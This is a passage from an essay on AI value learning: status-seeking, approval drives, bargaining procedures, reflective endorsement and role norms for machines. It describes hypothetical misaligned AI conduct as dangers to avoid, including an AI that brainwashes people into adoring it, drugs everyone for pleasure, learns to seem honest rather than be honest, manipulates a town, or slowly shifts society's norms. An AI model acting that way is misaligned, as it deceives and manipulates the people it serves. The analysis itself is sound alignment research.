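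Kosoy suggested that, at a minimum, an AI could give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person liked. Dai asked how this would work for people whose lives revolve around status, and whether some would fill their worlds with artificial people to lord it over. Kosoy agreed that some might and that this could be bad, but still preferred it to extinction.

She also sketched a bargaining procedure that would limit people's power over one another's lives. In the first round, the AI treats each person as if everyone else were already having the experiences that person wants them to have, so each can bargain only over their own experiences. If a woman wants her rival to feel humiliated, the AI counts that wish as satisfied and gives her no say over his life. The outcome of this round becomes the fallback for a second, in which people's full preferences count. The procedure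 depends on learning what people really prefer, but Dai pointed out that they could gain by exaggerating. Someone might claim that a tolerable outcome was worse than death to get a better offer.

### Whether status explains too much

One critic told Dai that "status" seemed to work as a "magic word" that could explain anything. If talking about status is evidence that it matters, and never mentioning it is evidence of self-deception, nothing can count against the theory. Dai agreed that the idea needs more scientific study, but thought some behavior was hard to explain without it, such as moral codes varying widely between communities, people abandoning their principles without having found a reason to, and whole groups drifting toward extremes.

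Another participant offered more ordinary explanations. Children absorb the beliefs of the people who raise them. People sometimes act on appetite or fear instead of principle. And when moderates leave a group, the remaining members are more extreme on average.

Researchers should be able to tell this last explanation apart from competition for status by following individual members. Suppose a group has 50 moderate members, who score 4 out of 10 for strictness, and 50 strict ones, who score 8. The average is 6. If 40 moderates leave, it rises to 7.3, although nobody has changed their mind. If members compete for status, those who stay should become stricter themselves, especially if strictness earns them respect. These could both happen in the same group. Status is a usable explanation when a theorist says in advance whose respect counts and what earns it. Dai has proposed testing explicit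 models of this kind on social movements.

### Status-seeking as a hopeful precedent

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* draws a more optimistic lesson from the same motive. Evolution is usually a cautionary tale in AI alignment because natural selection favored genes that left many copies, but people never acquired the goal of spreading their genes. Once they had reliable contraception, many chose sex without children. The post argues that the desire for status survived the move to modern life much better. People plan for decades to gain prestige in careers that did not exist when humans evolved, and they recognize prestige whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success.

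After a lot of criticism, the author defended the narrower claim that evolution can, at least sometimes, make an abstract concept into a long-term goal. Prestige is the main example. Nobody can list the sights and sounds that a person seeking prestige wants, and people pursue it on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. Some people had argued that evolution could only give humans goals close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar. Male sexual preferences seem to fit that view, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. The author adds that the narrower claim doesn't show that alignment is easy.

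The post also raises a good objection in a footnote. If "status" just means whatever people turn out to seek, they will always appear to have been aimed at it. A reviewer of the post made a similar point about grooming, which is a sign of status in some primates. Learning this had not made the reviewer seek grooming. Another commenter accepted that people often plan toward abstract goals, but noted that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people's various desires for respect aim at it.

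Byrnes thinks evolution's method works only for certain social goals. It relies on "I am happy" and "you are happy" sharing the concept of happiness, and no such overlap would help to instill a goal like spreading one's genes. He also mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. This would satisfy their desire for status without gaining them anyone's respect, much as contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children.

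Even if designers could instill a desire for approval just as reliably, they would still need to ask whether they should, because a machine that kept pursuing approval in every new situation would be the one that set out to persuade the whole town.

### Building social drives into machines

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a future AI that learns the way a human brain does, and asks what its programmers should reward. Rewarding it only for other people's pleasure would be dangerous, because it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Adding something like Approval Reward, the drive he proposes that humans have, might give it pride and respect for norms. But an AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then modify their brains so they could adore it more than any human now can.

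Byrnes writes part of the discussion as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries that people are honest partly because they can always imagine getting caught, and that a vastly more capable AI would have no such fear. The optimist answers that people also take pride in how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that this pride gives them no reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. Byrnes concludes that such pride could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

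Byrnes describes two ways in which a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends may admire people who know about wine, or Bob may love wine himself, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks designers should be wary of relying on the first way, in which the pride depends on other people's admiration. If they built an AI to want the approval of someone called Hugh, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how it seems.

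He would rather start with an innate dislike of feeling confused, which he hopes would grow into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed this way, and he admits that this may be partly why the plan appeals to him. He writes that without the human example, it would look like a "crazy and convoluted solution". The plan still includes a desire for some real people's approval, so designers would have to get the balance right.

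### Reading the goal from a whole program

Kosoy's method would score goals against a person's whole program, so it would count choices she never faces, such as whether to rewrite a town's opinions. Suppose the donor would refuse 19 out of 20 chances to do so. Compared with coin flips, those choices would give 15.6 bits of fit to "approval by the town's present standards" and almost none to "approval by any means". This would more than offset the few extra bits needed to describe the first goal.

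The machine would need to know her program, and nobody can read a program from a brain or fully reconstruct one from behavior. Her program may not contain a clear answer either. She might refuse a plan when someone calls it manipulation and accept the same plan when it is called public relations. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. The interpretation seems natural because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. If so, Kosoy's rule is one reasonable interpretation, and designers would have to choose to use it.

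In 2022 a critic of Kosoy's protocol pointed out a more specific problem. The protocol's underlying theory treats minds as computations, and in the version he examined, an AI could only place positive value on running them. Wanting someone's suffering to stop is partly wanting a computation not to run, so that version could not properly represent a basic moral goal. Kosoy had already acknowledged this limitation.

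### Collecting choices that separate the goals

A machine could also look for choices in which approval and stated values lead to different acts, as experimenters do when they hide a gift or offer an excuse. Suppose one person helps 57 percent of the time when others can see and 43 percent when they can't, a difference that matches the average effect in the experiments. The machine would need about 200 of her choices in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

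People who know that a machine is learning their values also have a reason to look good in front of it, because what it infers about them will affect what it does for them. If it watched them secretly, they could no longer trust it. Nobody could ethically give them a real chance to brainwash a town, so the machine would have to extrapolate from how they respond to small temptations to how they would respond to very large ones.

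### Mixtures of motives

Since people seem to have several motives, the machine might try to serve all of them. Suppose it gives a weight of w to approval and 1 − w to helping. The secret treatment is then worth 100(1 − w), and persuading the town is worth 1,000w. Persuasion wins if

w > 100/1,100 ≈ 9%

If the machine could make the admiration last ten years, it would choose persuasion at any weight on approval above 1 percent. A mixture that is almost entirely about helping can therefore lead to the same choice as pure approval-seeking, because a powerful machine can produce approval so easily.

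This would matter less if each extra point of approval were worth less to her than the last. If the value of approval grew with the square root of the amount, for instance, 1,000 points would count as about 32, and persuasion would win only if w were above 76 percent. But an ordinary life gives little evidence of how someone would value far more approval than anyone has ever had.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, partly because some humans are sociopaths and sadists. They favor a parliamentary approach. In a simple version, each set of values gets a number of delegates, who vote on what the AI should do. If nine in ten delegates represent helping, they can reject the plan to persuade the town no matter how much approval it offers. But someone has to decide how many delegates each set of values gets, and if six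 in ten represented approval, a simple majority vote could leave the children with nothing. The children might do better if delegates could trade votes.

### Deferring to what people endorse on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in about 2004 that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The donor would probably reject the persuasion plan on careful reflection. But the desire for approval may also influence what people conclude when they reflect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read their minds.

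One of Byrnes's examples is taking a high-paying job to give the money away. Most people used to assume that anyone who gave this reason really wanted the salary and the prestige. The practice has since become more common, and Byrnes thinks this is probably because a community now admires it. He also uses approval to explain why people are relaxed about their values changing. An AI that only wanted to cure cancer would try to preserve that desire, since losing it would make a cure less likely, but a person whose friends admire open-mindedness may be proud of changing her mind.

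If Byrnes is right, the donor could reach different values depending on whom she reflects with. A machine might have her discuss the same question with several very different groups and act only on the conclusions she reached with every group. This would remove some of each group's influence, though it might leave few conclusions to act on.

Dai has other doubts about reflection. People disagree about which arguments are good, and Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. AI may get better at persuading people than at philosophy, because philosophy offers few quick ways to check an answer. And if talking about status lowers a person's status, a group may never discuss how much status affects its morality.

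A commenter on *reminder morality is unsolved* was more hopeful about the work of the Meaning Alignment Institute. Its researchers asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. They had participants set their ideologies aside, consider what they would do in a real situation, and say which value was wiser in which context. The researchers say this helped Republicans and Democrats agree.

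In a 2025 paper on "full-stack alignment", the institute's researchers and others propose "thick models of value" that a machine could apply to new cases. Such a model would distinguish a lasting value, such as honesty, from a passing preference, an addiction or a political slogan. A machine that had recorded honesty as one of the donor's values could refuse to credit her with other people's ward, even though she had never received such an offer. It would still have to distinguish the values she holds from those she likes to be seen holding, since people may want a researcher's approval when they explain their values.

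### Norms for a role

A machine could avoid much of this difficulty by following the norms of a role instead of working out what its user ultimately wants. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues, more radically, that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. It says people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices, which are networks of actions together with the standards for judging them.

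A trustee who manages the donor's money must not lie about who paid for a ward or manipulate the town on her behalf, whether she wants approval or healthier children. A machine that followed the same rules would reject both plans without knowing her motive, which is a considerable advantage because motives are so hard to infer.

But knowing a trustee's duties wouldn't tell the machine whether the donor would rather pay for pain treatment or a concert hall, so it would still need to learn some of her preferences. Norms also come from communities, and competition can lead communities to adopt absurd ones, as in Dai's example of the broth.

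A capable machine might also change the norms it is supposed to follow. Byrnes's pessimist fears that an AI with some further goal would gradually shift society's norms until they allowed it to pursue that goal, perhaps without intending to. The optimist replies that an AI that cared about norms would notice and object to this pattern. To prevent this, a rule against manipulation would have to cover slow changes as well as sudden ones. It would also have to let the machine give its user an honest argument that might change her mind.
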